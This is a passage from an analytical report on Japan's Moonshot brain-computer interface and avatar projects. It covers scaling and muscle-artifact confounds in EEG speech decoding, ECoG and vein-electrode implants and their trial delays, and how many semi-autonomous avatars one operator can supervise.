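where D is the amount of data and the exponent b says how quickly the error falls. With a known exponent, a developer can estimate what another thousand hours would bring.

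Sato and colleagues measured accuracy with training sets of several sizes and fitted a straight line to the results. Accuracy was still rising at the largest size, and they concluded that more data would improve it further. They gave no exponent, so their law only describes a trend, and nobody can use it to calculate how many hours of data a reliable speech aid would need.

Accuracy can't keep rising this fast for long. Roughly ten times as much data raised top-1 accuracy about nineteenfold. Even if accuracy grew only in proportion to the data from now on, doubling the data again would raise it from 48.5% to 97%. It's impossible to tell from these data whether accuracy will level off at 55% or at 95%.

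More hours of recording also cover more vocabulary. Accuracy rose with the share of test words that had already appeared in training, so part of the improvement may come from repeated words. Sato and colleagues suggest that hundreds of hours might be enough to learn how a brain represents language, since people use a limited number of common words. But this pattern could equally mean that progress slows once the training data contain most everyday words.

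The decoder might also be matching rhythm. The group could tell from the EEG vectors alone whether the man was speaking or silent in each tenth of a second, with 89% accuracy. Each five-second window has its own pattern of speech and pauses, which would rule out many of the 512 candidates even if the decoder recognised no sounds. The study doesn't separate matching rhythm from recognising words.

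The choice of sound network also greatly affected accuracy. When the researchers replaced wav2vec 2.0 with Whisper, a widely used speech-recognition model, top-1 accuracy with the same EEG was 10.6%, compared with 28.8% when they used Encodec, an audio-compression model.

Araya's advantage over Meta's earlier work seems to come from having more hours of recordings. When the group cut its training data to 2.9 hours, similar to what Meta had used, its decoder did worse than Meta's. For one of these comparisons, Sato and colleagues report a top-10 accuracy of 23.9% in one place and 10.5% in another, but both are below Meta's 25.7%. They suggest that speaking may be harder to decode than listening.

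Adding other people's data does not always extend the trend. In *Predicting Cognitive Tasks from Single-Channel EEG through Task-Semantic Alignment*, Kanai (2026) tried to identify what task a person was doing from a single EEG channel. Pre-training on about 585 hours of unlabelled EEG made almost no difference, raising accuracy from 34.4% to 35.4% on one test and lowering it from 20.9% to 20.1% on another. Adding datasets that covered only one or a few tasks sometimes made the results worse. These were not speech tasks, but the results suggest that the kind of data matters as well as the number of hours.

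### Brain or muscle?

The muscle activity that EEG electrodes pick up during speech can be strong enough to hide the brain's signals. It also carries a lot of information about speech, because different sounds require different movements. A decoder that learned to rely on this activity would fail for paralysed people, who most need such a decoder.

To address this risk in the 175-hour study, Sato and colleagues first applied a filter that continually estimated how much of the eye and lip signals had leaked into each EEG channel and subtracted that part.

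They then gave the trained decoder muscle signals instead of EEG. If it relied only on brain activity, its top-10 accuracy should have fallen to the chance level of 2%. Instead, it was 29% with the signal from around the eye and about 14% with the signals from the lips, so the decoder had clearly learned something that was also present in the facial signals.

To get rid of this, the group trained new versions on a mixture:

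X = (1 − α) × EEG + α × EMG

The muscle signal (EMG) came from a different window than the EEG, so it corresponded to the wrong phrase. The researchers chose α at random between 0 and 0.95, so the muscle signal sometimes made up nearly the whole input. A decoder could do well only by ignoring the muscle signal. After this training, top-10 accuracy from muscle signals alone fell to 3–7%, while accuracy from EEG stayed at about 70%.

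This is good evidence that the new versions did not depend on signals from the lips and eye, but weaker evidence that they depended on the brain, because the group had no electrodes on the jaw, tongue or throat. One of the main chewing muscles lies on the side of the head, directly beneath the electrodes for the language regions. Its signal reaches those electrodes without passing the lips, so a decoder could still use jaw activity even if it used nothing that the lip electrodes recorded. The 48.5% also comes from the version without the mixed training. For the protected versions, the researchers reported only top-10 accuracy.

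Araya's later recordings confirm that the contamination is large. *A 1000-hour EEG–EMG–audio dataset of Japanese speech production* (Sato, Horiguchi and colleagues, 2026) compares speech with the pauses between utterances. The brain's electrical activity normally gets weaker at higher frequencies, whereas muscle activity extends well into that range. In all three participants, the raw EEG between 60 and 118 hertz got stronger with frequency during speech and weaker with frequency during pauses. The slope was higher during speech than during pauses in 841 of 853 recordings.

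The rise appeared in every channel, which suggests that the muscle signal entered through the reference electrode, against which the equipment measures all the others. A standard correction, subtracting the average of all the electrodes, removed most of it. Coherence between the EEG and the face muscles, which measures how closely the two signals move together on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.28–0.62 to 0.005–0.016, close to the level expected by chance. But subtracting the average removes only what all the electrodes share, so it would not remove the activity of a jaw muscle that lies under only a few of them. The researchers warn against treating high-frequency activity in these recordings as a brain signal without further checks.

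The group has also examined what an EEG decoder relies on to identify spoken words. Sato and colleagues found that an EEG electrode's importance to the decoder could not be explained by how much information it shared with the muscle recordings. The decoder also relied on different moments than one trained on muscle signals alone. These findings make it unlikely that the EEG decoder was simply using the same muscle signals, but they also depend on where the muscle electrodes were placed.

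Speech information reaches the scalp even when a person isn't speaking. Meta's participants listened in silence, and software still identified what they heard better than chance. The low EEG scores give a rough idea of how weak the signal is without muscle activity. Araya's decoder, which is used while people speak, most likely relies on a mixture of brain and muscle activity, but no experiment has yet measured the proportions.

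An experiment's design, like muscle activity, can produce misleading results. *CIPHER*, an April 2026 paper, tested EEG from 24 people. Its software was almost always right on simple two-way choices between speech sounds, but differences in when the sounds began, and the way the experiment grouped its trials, could have revealed the answers. On a harder test with 11 speech sounds, the word error rate was about 67% for real words.

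### When muscle signals are welcome

Many patients can still move parts of their face long after they lose their speech. For them it doesn't matter whether a signal comes from the brain or a muscle, as long as the computer gets the word right. Araya therefore built systems that use both kinds of signal.

In *A Silent Speech Decoding System from EEG and EMG*, Inoue, Sato and colleagues (2025) used electrodes on the scalp and face to record signals from eight healthy people and one patient with a progressive neuromuscular disease as they silently mouthed words. The patient depended on a ventilator, could not produce voice and could move the mouth only a little. The patient chose the 64 test words for their usefulness in daily life.

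The researchers wanted to know whether recordings of other people would help. These recordings came from different devices with electrodes in different places, so the researchers added a software layer that converts each person's signals into a common format. They then trained one model on 220 hours of data.

In 2026 Inoue, Hatakeyama and Kita replaced the cap with a lightweight device that records EEG around the ear. They tested it on 24 healthy people and one person with incomplete locked-in syndrome, a condition that leaves almost the whole body paralysed. They added 72 hours of these recordings to their earlier data, bringing the total to 282 hours. The table gives the accuracy of both systems on a choice among 64 words, where random guessing would be right 1.6% of the time.

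| System and test | Healthy participants | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| Scalp and face electrodes, trained on one person's data | 70.1% | 13.2% |
| Scalp and face electrodes, trained on all data | 95.3% | 54.5% |
| Around-ear device, tested on recordings | 56.6% | 47.3% |
| Around-ear device, live use | 47.2% | 26.5% |

The patient in the 2025 study gained the most from other people's data, with accuracy rising fourfold. This is probably the most useful finding in Araya's speech work, because a person who tires quickly can't record hundreds of hours of data. In the around-ear study, though, data from the locked-in participant were about four times as useful as the same amount from healthy people.

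Neither result shows much about how well speech can be read from the brain. The 2025 study doesn't report accuracy for EEG without the muscle signals, and one of its tests suggests that muscles matter a lot. When the group adapted the model trained on Japanese recordings to an English speaker's data, which consisted only of facial EMG, the error rate for speech sounds fell from 61.5% to about 50%. What the model had learned about muscles was therefore useful even without brain signals. Inoue and colleagues also attribute the patient's lower score to mouth movements, which differed from those of healthy people and may have been too similar from one word to the next.

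The around-ear device is easier to wear, but its electrodes sit close to the jaw, and the live results are modest. By the information formula applied earlier to BrainNet, a 26.5% success rate with 64 words conveys about 0.8 bits a word, slightly less than one answer from a reliable yes-or-no switch. A menu of the top five guesses would help, since they included the right word 49% of the time, but a switch may still be the better tool for someone who can control one.

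### A thousand hours from three men

In June 2026 Araya released JapanEEG, the dataset used in the comparison of speech and pauses. It contains 1,020 hours of recordings from three healthy men aged 22, 32 and 44, made with three EEG systems. About 540 of those hours are segmented events, made up of 456 hours of speaking aloud, 57 of listening and 28 of imagined speech. The rest of the 1,020 hours is mostly pauses.

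JapanEEG, with 1,020 hours of recordings, is by far the largest public EEG dataset of people producing speech. The next largest that Sato and colleagues list has a little more than 45 hours. But one of JapanEEG's three participants, all men, supplied about 814 of its hours, and the other two used only one of the EEG systems. *Brain-to-Language Decoding (2026)*, a survey, lists JapanEEG beside several datasets with between 10 and 29 participants each. Those are better for testing whether a method works on different people, while JapanEEG is better for studying the same person over many days.

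EEG changes from one day to the next, partly because the electrodes never sit in exactly the same place, so a user has to recalibrate the system by recording new examples before it works properly. Sato and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the group adapted a decoder to a session seven months later with 30 minutes of new data, and to a second person with additional training. In the 2025 silent-speech study, a new healthy participant reached more than 80% accuracy after a few practice sessions, but the patient's results on new days stayed lower. *AESSI (2026)*, from another group, describes an around-ear interface meant for reuse on later days without recalibration.

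Many potential users can't move their mouths, so the decoder would have to work on speech they only imagine. Imagined speech would also be a cleaner test of whether a system reads the brain, because the face stays still. But it is hard to collect. For JapanEEG, one man listened to five seconds of his own voice, pressed a key and repeated the words in his head for the next five seconds. Nobody could check when he thought of each word, or whether his mind wandered. The electrodes may also have recorded brain activity from pressing the key. The dataset paper reports no decoding accuracy for this material.

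Duraisamy, Dubiel and colleagues have tried to spare people some of this work by training a classifier on spoken words and transferring it to imagined ones. Whether this can work depends on how similar the brain activity is in the two cases, and Araya's findings on that have changed. Sato and colleagues reported in the abstract of their word-decoding study that decoders for spoken and imagined words relied on significantly overlapping moments. The JapanEEG paper, describing what appears to be the published version of that study, reports that similar electrodes contributed in both cases but at different times. A decoder that had learned the timing of spoken words would therefore need adjusting for imagined ones.

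Recordings from inside the skull are more encouraging. Maghsoudi, Chillale and Shamma (2026) trained simple decoders on speech that people said aloud, mimed or imagined, and found that a decoder trained on one kind generally worked on the others. But *Imagined speech can be decoded from low- and cross-frequency intracranial EEG features* (Proix and colleagues, 2022) describes the signals of imagined speech as weak and variable even with electrodes on the brain. In the study's 13 epilepsy patients, high-frequency activity was most useful for decoding spoken words, while decoding imagined words also depended on lower frequencies. The skull weakens the signal further, so a decoder trained on one kind of speech may not work on the others when the recordings come from the scalp.

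### Was the project first, and who is ahead?

The Japanese government has credited the project with finding the first scaling law in brain data. Araya has a good case for a narrower claim, since its July 2024 preprint used 175 hours of speech from one person, far more than earlier EEG studies had. The following year, Banville and colleagues released a paper on scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity.

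However, "brain data" covers much more than one man's spoken Japanese, and other groups were pursuing the same idea around the same time. In *The Brain's Bitter Lesson* (2025), Jayalath, Landau and colleagues developed a way to scale up speech decoding by learning from many people and datasets at once. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (2025), d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues used EEG and MEG from 723 people who read or heard five million words in total. Meta had also trained a single decoder on a large group of listeners two years before Araya's preprint. In the October 2026 paper, Kanai lists much of this work and does not claim to be the first to show scaling in EEG. Araya published a trend without an equation, so a fairer description than the government's would be "an early demonstration that EEG speech decoding improves with far more data".

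Meta achieved the best results from outside the skull in 2026, using MEG. *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings (2026)* introduced Brain2Qwerty v2, which reconstructs sentences from people's brain activity as they type. Nine volunteers typed 22,000 sentences in total, over ten hours of recording each. The software got 39% of words wrong on average, and The Decoder reported 22% for the best participant. This task is harder than Araya's because the software has to produce the sentence instead of choosing from a list of 512 recordings.

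Typing also avoids part of the muscle problem, since the finger muscles are far from the head. But the system may depend on the brain's commands to the fingers, and so decode movement as much as language. The Next Web's *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) pointed out that the people the system is meant for can't type. The system also needs a room-sized scanner and does not work in real time.

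Better pre-training may reduce the need for very large recordings. *MEG-XL*, a 2026 model, learns from two-and-a-half-minute stretches of MEG instead of stretches lasting a few seconds. In one comparison, it needed about one hour of a person's data to match a conventionally trained decoder that used 50 hours.

That model also relies on MEG, which has a large advantage over EEG. In *Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity*, Levy, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the first version of Brain2Qwerty with both methods on 35 volunteers who typed sentences from memory. With MEG, it got 29% of characters wrong on average, and 18% for the best participant. With EEG, which uses electrodes on the scalp and is much closer to something a patient could use at home, it got 65% wrong.

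## What do implants and electrodes in blood vessels add?

An electrode inside the skull picks up a stronger signal from a smaller area of the brain than one on the scalp. The best implants abroad now let people who have lost their speech talk again. Goal 1 supports two such devices, both from Osaka. Masayuki Hirata's wireless ECoG implant belongs to Ishiguro's project, and Takufumi Yanagisawa's electrode for the brain's veins belongs to Kanai's. In November 2026 Hirata's company was still preparing its first clinical trial, and Yanagisawa's group was some years from its first human study.

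### Why the signal is stronger and more local

When many neighbouring nerve cells are active together, they drive a small current through the tissue around them, and an electrode measures the resulting voltage. A simple model treats the head as one uniform conductor and the active patch of cortex as a tiny battery pointing towards the surface. An electrode at height h above the cortex, and a distance d to the side of the patch, then measures

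V ∝ h / (h² + d²)^(3/2)

Directly over the patch of active cells, d is zero and the voltage is proportional to 1/h². An ECoG electrode 2 mm above the cells would therefore measure about 56 times the voltage that a scalp electrode would measure 15 mm above them.

If a second, equally active patch lies 10 mm to the side, the ECoG electrode picks up about 130 times as much from the patch beneath it as from the neighbour. The scalp electrode picks up only 1.7 times as much, so its signal hardly distinguishes the two. The distances are illustrative, and the model leaves out the skull, which would increase the difference between the electrodes.

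Iwata, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) explain in *Microendovascular Neural Recording from Cortical and Deep Vessels with High Precision* that the dura mater (the tough membrane under the skull) and the fluid around the brain also weaken fast activity more than slow activity. This matters for Hirata's implant because it decodes the fast signals that appear in the motor cortex when a person intends to move.

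Needle-shaped electrodes that penetrate the brain can record the firing of small groups of cells, which carries the most information. But Iwata and colleagues describe these interfaces as highly invasive and prone to unstable signals. ECoG captures less information but leaves the brain tissue intact. A surgeon still has to open the skull under general anaesthesia.

*Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) reviews the known harms, which include neurological and wound complications around the time of surgery, blocked veins, side effects of stimulation, and changes in the device or its materials over time. People who come to depend on an implant can also lose its benefits if it stops working. Nobody can yet rank penetrating, surface and venous devices by safety, because the studies are small, sometimes count the same participants twice, and measure the time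 at risk in different ways. Tu advises against calling any of these designs generally safe.

### From an intention to a typed character

Hirata's group first worked with patients who had electrodes in their skulls temporarily, as part of treatment for epilepsy or severe pain. These patients controlled a robotic arm in real time. One severely paralysed person with ALS later controlled a robot hand through a wired implant, according to a catalogue of the University of Osaka's medical projects (University of Osaka, 2023). The wireless version is meant to do the same without a cable through the skin, which would make it practical to use at home.

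News On Japan's *Japan Startup Targets Brain Implant Trials in 2027* describes how a patient would type with it:

1. A cursor moves step by step through a grid of Japanese characters.
2. When it reaches the right one, the patient thinks about closing a hand.
3. A sheet of electrodes inside the skull picks up the change in brain activity.
4. Software recognises the pattern and converts it into a mouse click, which selects the character.

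Hirata plans to begin with a "switch" that operates existing communication aids, according to Yanagisawa Lab's *February 18, a symposium on invasive BMI was held* (2026). The patient gives the computer only a click, and the timing of the click determines the letter. Decoding speech is a long-term aim.

This method is reliable but slow. Suppose the grid has ten columns of five characters, and the cursor first moves across the columns and then down the chosen one. If all characters are equally common, the average selection takes 5.5 steps across and 3 down. At half a second a step, that is 4.25 seconds, or about 14 characters a minute. To reach 50 a minute, the cursor would have to move every 0.14 seconds, too fast for most people to follow. Word prediction would help by letting the user pick a whole word with one click.

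In its August 2025 review of Kanai's project, JST reported much faster typing through invasive BMIs, at more than 20 to 50 characters a minute, which it called world-leading. JST didn't identify the participants, task, laboratory or paper, so it is impossible to tell whether the users were paralysed, whether the characters were phonetic kana or Chinese characters, or whether the count includes text that software filled in. The figure is also hard to reconcile with Hagita's claim that people entered words faster than on a smartphone, since many people easily exceed 50 characters a minute on a phone. It can't come from Yanagisawa's picture study with epilepsy patients, which involved no typing.

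The signals that produce a click can also move a robot arm. The decoder needs to recognise only a few intentions, such as opening or closing the hand, because the robot can compute the arm's path and grip. At the symposium in February 2026, Hirata argued that a robot's autonomy can make up for uncertain decoding. This approach, called shared control, suits an implant that gives few but dependable commands. Hagita also lists grasping and moving objects with a robot arm among the functions planned for ALS patients. These plans are separate from the stage performances with brain-driven arms in Minamizawa's project.

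### Whose words are they?

Hirata proposed language models as a second way to make up for uncertain decoding. In the version Hagita described in April 2025, an ALS patient enters a short, simple sentence through the implant, and dialogue software from Ishiguro's project turns it into natural conversation. Hagita mentioned no participants, test results or paper for this step.

Software of this kind usually gives a language model the conversation so far and the user's few words, and the model writes the reply that the user most probably intends. If a nurse asks about lunch and the patient enters "later", the model might write "I'm not hungry yet. Could I have it in an hour?", which adds a reason and a time that the patient didn't give.

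This makes conversation much faster, but most of the extra speed comes from the model, not the brain. A patient who chooses one of four draft replies supplies two bits of information, whether the reply is three words long or thirty. A typing speed that counts the whole sentence therefore mainly measures how much text the model adds. A fair comparison between implants would count only what the user entered, or check how often the finished sentence was what the user meant.

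A language model can also hide the decoder's mistakes. In Japanese, "ikitai" means "I want to go" and "itai" means "it hurts", so missing one character turns a request to go out into a complaint of pain. A listener who saw only "itai" might suspect a typing error, but would be far more likely to believe it if the model had expanded it into a polite, complete sentence about where it hurts.

Ishiguro's project goes further with what it calls "moral computing", which rewrites an operator's inappropriate remarks as polite ones while, according to the project, keeping the intention the same. Such rewriting is reasonable for someone serving customers through a robot, who would have to be polite anyway. But a paralysed person may want to be rude, and sometimes may want only to express anger.

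The obvious remedy is to show users the draft before the computer speaks it, and let them reject it or switch to the literal text. Each check takes at least one more click, which loses some of the time saved. Many users would probably skip the check for small talk, but they should not be able to skip it for a decision about treatment. People with ALS often die within two to five years without a ventilator, and a doctor who asks whether a patient wants one needs an answer that the patient wrote.

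### An electrode in a vein

Endovascular interfaces are older than Kanai's project. The review *Endovascular approaches to neural interfacing* dates the first recording of brain activity from inside a blood vessel to 1973, when doctors used the magnetic tip of a catheter as an electrode. The best-known modern device is the Stentrode, a mesh tube fitted with electrodes, which the American company Synchron makes. Researchers used it to record brain activity in sheep for up to 190 days, and paralysed people have since used it to control computers and other equipment.

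The Stentrode sits in the superior sagittal sinus, a large vein that runs along the top of the brain between the two halves. The part of the motor cortex next to it controls the feet. The areas for the hands and mouth, which are the most useful for typing and speech, lie further down the side of the brain. To reach them, a device must enter the small veins on the brain's surface, and the Stentrode is too stiff and thick to do so.

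The Osaka device is meant to work as follows, according to the University of Osaka's *スタートアップ「株式会社 ivec」を設立* (2026) and the pig experiments:

1. Under local anaesthetic, a doctor guides a fine catheter through the large veins of the body and neck into the skull.
2. The catheter continues from the sagittal sinus into a surface vein 2 to 3 mm wide, near the hand or mouth area.
3. The doctor leaves a thin, flexible electrode there. It records through the wall of the vein.
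4. A lead carries the signal to a transmitter under the skin of the chest, which sends it to a computer outside the body.

Sekitani's *Intravascular Stretchable Electronics for Minimally Invasive BMI* describes a thin-film electrode whose helical shape lets it stretch and bend with the vein. The film is made of soft polymers that help prevent blood clots.

For the published test, Iwata and colleagues made simpler electrodes from ordinary guidewires, the fine wires that doctors use to steer catheters, by stripping the coating from the ends to expose the metal. They tested them in eight anaesthetised pigs. They inserted the wires through a vein in the groin and took about two hours to place them in the sagittal sinus, then another hour to move them into the brain's surface veins.

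In five pigs, electrodes in the surface veins recorded stronger signals than electrodes in the sinus at low and middle frequencies. In one animal the difference was 4 decibels, or about 2.5 times the power. At high frequencies (60 to 90 hertz) the difference was not statistically significant.

The signals from the surface veins were also more local. The researchers stimulated a nerve in each front leg in turn, which should produce a larger response on the opposite side of the brain. Electrodes in the surface veins showed this difference in all three pigs tested, while those in the sinus showed it in only one. Sending current to the brain through the wires could also make a pig's lip, eyelid or shoulder twitch.

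The University of Osaka announced the experiment in *Less invasive brainwave recording breakthrough* (2025) and called the accuracy "comparable to traditional methods". Five months later, the university described it as equal to or better than recording with the skull open. The evidence for both statements comes from two pigs. In one, the comparison electrodes lay outside the dura, and the electrodes in the vein recorded a similar signal and a clearer difference between left and right. In the other, the comparison electrodes lay directly on the brain, as they do in much ECoG work, and recorded significantly more high-frequency power than those in the vein. Hirata's decoder relies on high frequencies, so recording from the vein may lose some of the information that matters most for a BMI.

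The experiment could not show whether the wires are safe to leave in place. Recording sessions lasted five to six hours, and the pigs received heparin, a drug that prevents clots. A clot in a vein on the surface of the human brain could cause a stroke. Iwata and colleagues found no sign of damaged vessels but wrote that the risk of clotting still needs study.

The recordings that were still good on day 49 come from different work with the thin-film electrode. Hagita reported them to the Cabinet Office in April 2025, and in a conference abstract that year Sekitani described 49 days of continuous recording without clots or loss of signal. This result matters more for patients than the guidewire study because the electrode is designed to stay in the vein, but much less detail about it has been published. Someone with ALS would also need the device for years, far longer than these seven weeks.

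By October 2025 the group had done more than 30 pig experiments and had placed the device in a plastic model of human surface veins, according to a summary by the Japan Agency for Medical Research and Development (AMED), which funds the work. The group's next step was to test long-term placement and safety in large animals.

### What happened to the trial planned for 2025?

In an April 2025 presentation, Hagita said that a trial of a fully wireless implant for ALS patients would begin before the fiscal year ended in March 2026. In November 2026, News On Japan reported that an Osaka start-up called "G-Med" was preparing to begin trials in 2027 at the earliest. "G-Med" appears to be a misspelling of JiMED, which Hirata founded in 2020 to bring the implant to market. This is almost certainly the same trial, since the university, the type of device and the patients all match, and the date had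 already slipped several times.

| Date of statement | Source | Expected start |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | University of Osaka | 2023 |
| March 2024 | University of Osaka | Fiscal 2024 |
| April 2025 | Hagita | Fiscal 2025 |
| November 2026 | News On Japan | 2027 at the earliest |

The trial missed its 2025 date. In September 2025 a television report, noted on the Hirata Laboratory's news page, still gave that date for the trial and 2028 for practical use. In January 2026, with less than three months of the fiscal year left, the laboratory was only aiming to apply. On 2 July 2026 it announced that the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency, Japan's regulator, had accepted its notification of the trial, an important regulatory step. JiMED now expects a product around 2030.

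Part of the delay may be because Japan had no established route for approving such a device. JiMED itself led a state-funded project to write development guidance for implanted BMIs, and AMED scheduled the project to finish in March 2026. Engineering also limits these implants, because one with more electrodes has to transmit more data, which takes more power and produces more heat inside the head.

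The Moonshot programme deserves only part of the credit or blame. Hirata's group had been developing implants for about 15 years with partners including the manufacturers Nihon Kohden and Murata. JiMED also received 265 million yen for fiscal 2024 and 2025 from NEDO, another government funding agency. NEDO's *ワイヤレス植込型BMIシステム医療機器の開発・事業化（株式会社JiMED）* lists the ALS trial among the intended uses of this money.

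The vein electrode is further from use in patients. On 30 October 2025 Yanagisawa, Sekitani, the neurosurgeon Hajime Nakamura and an entrepreneur founded a company, ivec, to develop it. When the university announced this in March 2026, it set targets of three years for the first research in people and five years for a formal clinical trial. That puts the first patient in about 2029 and the trial in about 2031, after the Moonshot project's ten years end. Another Japanese team, Yuji Matsumaru's at the University of Tsukuba, had already begun trials in 2024 of an electrode that records from a large vein, though to diagnose epilepsy and not to control a machine.

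### How far ahead are implants abroad?

In June 2026, researchers at the University of California, Davis, published two years of results from a man with ALS who uses a speech implant at home. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he used it every day without researchers present and works full time. The length of use is as impressive as the accuracy, because many earlier BMIs worked only in short laboratory sessions.

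A Shanghai team's results are the most useful comparison for Japanese typing speeds. In September 2026 the team gave a woman with ALS two wireless implants, one to read the brain signals behind Mandarin's tones. After little more than a month of training, the system decoded about 80 characters a minute with more than 95% accuracy when she tried to speak aloud, according to Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026). When she spoke silently, it decoded about 110 a minute with more than 90% accuracy. She was not limited to a fixed list of words.

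This is between 1.6 and 5.5 times the speed JST reported for Kanai's project. The real gap may be wider, since a Chinese character represents a syllable and often a whole word, while many Japanese words take several kana. Each foreign result comes from one person, so it shows what is possible but not what a typical patient should expect.

JiMED's closest rival is the Geneva company ABILITY Neurotech (2026). In May it received approval in the Netherlands for the first long-term study of its own wireless ECoG implant, also in people with ALS. NEDO's description of JiMED's device as a world first in wireless implants will therefore be hard to defend by the time the device reaches the market.

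| Device | Where it records | Stage in late 2026 | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| JiMED, Osaka | Brain surface, wireless | Regulator accepted trial notification; start expected in 2027 | An ALS patient moved a robot hand with the earlier wired version |
| ivec, Osaka | Small surface veins | Animal tests | 49 days of recording |
| UC Davis | Inside the skull | Two years of daily use by one person | 99% accuracy |
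| Shanghai team | Two implants, wireless | One person, implanted in September | 80–110 characters a minute |
| ABILITY Neurotech | Brain surface, wireless | Approved to begin a trial | None yet |

Kanai's project has responded partly by recruiting Edward Chang, whose San Francisco laboratory develops speech implants, and David Grayden from Melbourne. Hagita said the aim of bringing in leading foreign BMI researchers was to share information and become more competitive. Grayden co-authored the pig study, which suggests a working partnership. Chang's contribution is less clear.

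At the February 2026 symposium, few participants thought Japan was ideally placed to bring invasive BMIs to market. They cited a shortage of money and experienced staff and the lack of a large Japanese implant maker, but also saw advantages in cheaper trials, good materials and generous early grants. Yanagisawa expects several kinds of implant to coexist because patients' needs differ. The vein electrode has the better chance of adding something that foreign groups lack, since the Stentrode can't reach the hand and mouth areas. To do so, it will have to record speech signals as well as a surface implant does and stay in a human vein for years without causing a clot.

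## How can one person work through many avatars, and how much does the AI do?

Under shared control, a robot arm works out its own grip for a paralysed patient, and a shop robot chats with customers until it gets stuck. Goal 1's robot projects use shared control in two arrangements. Hiroshi Ishiguro's project mainly studies one operator with several avatars, usually in conversation with customers or patients. Kouta Minamizawa's project studies this too, as well as several operators sharing one avatar. In March 2026 Hagita reported that one person had operated up to 20 avatars and that up to three people had operated one. The studies that compared a human operator with AI working alone involved only two or three conversations at a time.

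### When the avatar needs a person

*Acceptance of cybernetic avatars for capability enhancement* (2026) describes these avatars as hybrids that can perform tasks on their own while a person controls or supervises them. The idea is older than the programme. In *Field trial for simultaneous teleoperation of mobile social robots* (2009), Glas, Kanda and colleagues had one operator control four robots that moved around and talked to people. In *Field Trial of a Networked Robot at a Train Station* (2011), Shiomi, Sakamoto and colleagues built a robot that could detect situations it couldn't handle and request an operator. Ishiguro and Hagita co-authored both papers. Hagita has claimed that the world was still at one avatar per person when Goal 1 took up the challenge, which overlooks this earlier work.

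One of the first systems from Ishiguro's project was for "attentive listening", in which a robot or on-screen character encourages someone, often an older person, to keep talking. Kawahara, Muramatsu and colleagues (2021), in *Semi-autonomous avatar enabling unconstrained parallel conversations*, programmed it to look for three signs of trouble:

- The user has said nothing for ten seconds.
- More than half of the avatar's replies in the last minute were inappropriate, in the judgement of a language model.
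- The user has lost interest, in the judgement of software that analyses what both sides have said.

The system decides once a minute whether to bring in the operator. If it does, it gives the operator ten seconds' notice, the reason, and a transcript with the names of people and places highlighted. The operator talks to the user until the conversation recovers, then the AI takes over again. If the operator is busy, the AI has to keep chatting.

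The weak point was detecting trouble. The software judged replies correctly only 68.4% of the time and the user's interest 70.0% of the time, though both were yes-or-no judgments. An avatar with this software would often request help it didn't need, or carry on when the conversation was already failing.

An operator who joins a conversation halfway through also has to find out what it is about. *Simultaneous Dialogue Services Using Multiple Semiautonomous Robots in Multiple Locations* (Sakai, Kawata and colleagues, 2024) describes a solution that used pairs of robots at an aquarium in Osaka. The robots asked visitors which animals they liked. When the operator was ready to recommend a souvenir, one robot summed up the conversation aloud and asked the other for a suggestion, and the operator answered through the second robot. The operator could also press a button to make the first robot ask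 about the price. These exchanges sounded to visitors like two robots chatting, and they gave the operator time to think.

### How many avatars can one person handle?

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed two measurements for estimating it. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops too far. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to understand a robot's situation, decide what to do and give the instruction. The estimate is

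fan-out = NT / IT + 1

The number of robots one operator can handle, called the fan-out, is NT/IT + 1, where NT (neglect time) is how long a robot can work alone and IT (interaction time) is how long it then needs the operator. While one robot works alone, the operator has time to help NT/IT others, and the added 1 counts the first robot. If an avatar can talk to a customer for four minutes and then needs a person for one minute, the fan-out is 4/1 + 1 = 5. This agrees with Kawahara and colleagues, who calculated that one operator could serve five customers if the AI handled 80% of the dialogue.

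The formula also works backwards. If each interaction takes 30 seconds, the AI has to manage alone for the following times:

| Avatars per operator | Share of the operator's time for each avatar | Neglect time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 2 minutes |
| 10 | 10% | 4.5 minutes |
| 20 | 5% | 9.5 minutes |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 8 hours 20 minutes |

Estimates based on these times are too optimistic, because they assume that avatars never need help at the same time. In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) discuss a version of the estimate that adds waiting time to the interaction time. With a neglect time of 4.5 minutes and a wait of 30 seconds before each 30-second interaction, the estimate falls from 10 avatars to 5.5.

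They also tested the formulas on 12 people, who directed simulated robots to collect objects from a maze before it blew up. Each person had eight minutes and two, four, six or eight robots. The number of objects collected stopped rising at six robots, and people left more robots behind with six or eight than with two or four. The best team size was therefore between four and six. People also became worse at choosing which robot to help as the team grew. None of the formulas consistently predicted the best size. One reason was that people with few robots interrupted them more often, which shortened the measured neglect time.

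The original 2030 target was for one person to operate more than ten avatars as quickly and accurately as one. An avatar with its own operator never has to wait for help, but avatars that share an operator sometimes do. Suppose ten avatars share one operator, and each needs help at random moments, for a random length of time that averages 30 seconds. If each avatar can work alone for an average of 4.5 minutes before it needs help (its neglect time), the average wait is about a minute by standard queueing theory, which is a long silence in a conversation. To cut the wait to ten seconds, each avatar would have to work alone for about 17 minutes at a time, with the AI doing about 97% of the work.

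Accuracy is harder still, because the operator can't correct mistakes in conversations they aren't following. Suppose a person gives a wrong answer 1% of the time and the AI 5% of the time. If the AI gives 97% of the answers, about 4.9% of all answers are wrong, hardly better than the 5% with no operator. To meet the target, the AI has to be about as accurate as a person in everything it does alone and recognise the cases it can't handle.

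Some physical tasks may already leave the operator with little to do. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on robot learning, reports that a robot practising one task worked by itself for 2,472 seconds and needed 21 seconds of help from a person. On another task, it worked for 1,365 seconds and needed 42 seconds of help. At these rates, ten robots would keep one operator busy for an average of 8.5% of the time on the first task and 31% on the second. Because this calculation is based on a single robot, it doesn't show how often several robots would need help at once. Delays in getting help also matter less when a robot is practising than when it is serving a customer.

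### Demonstrations and comparisons

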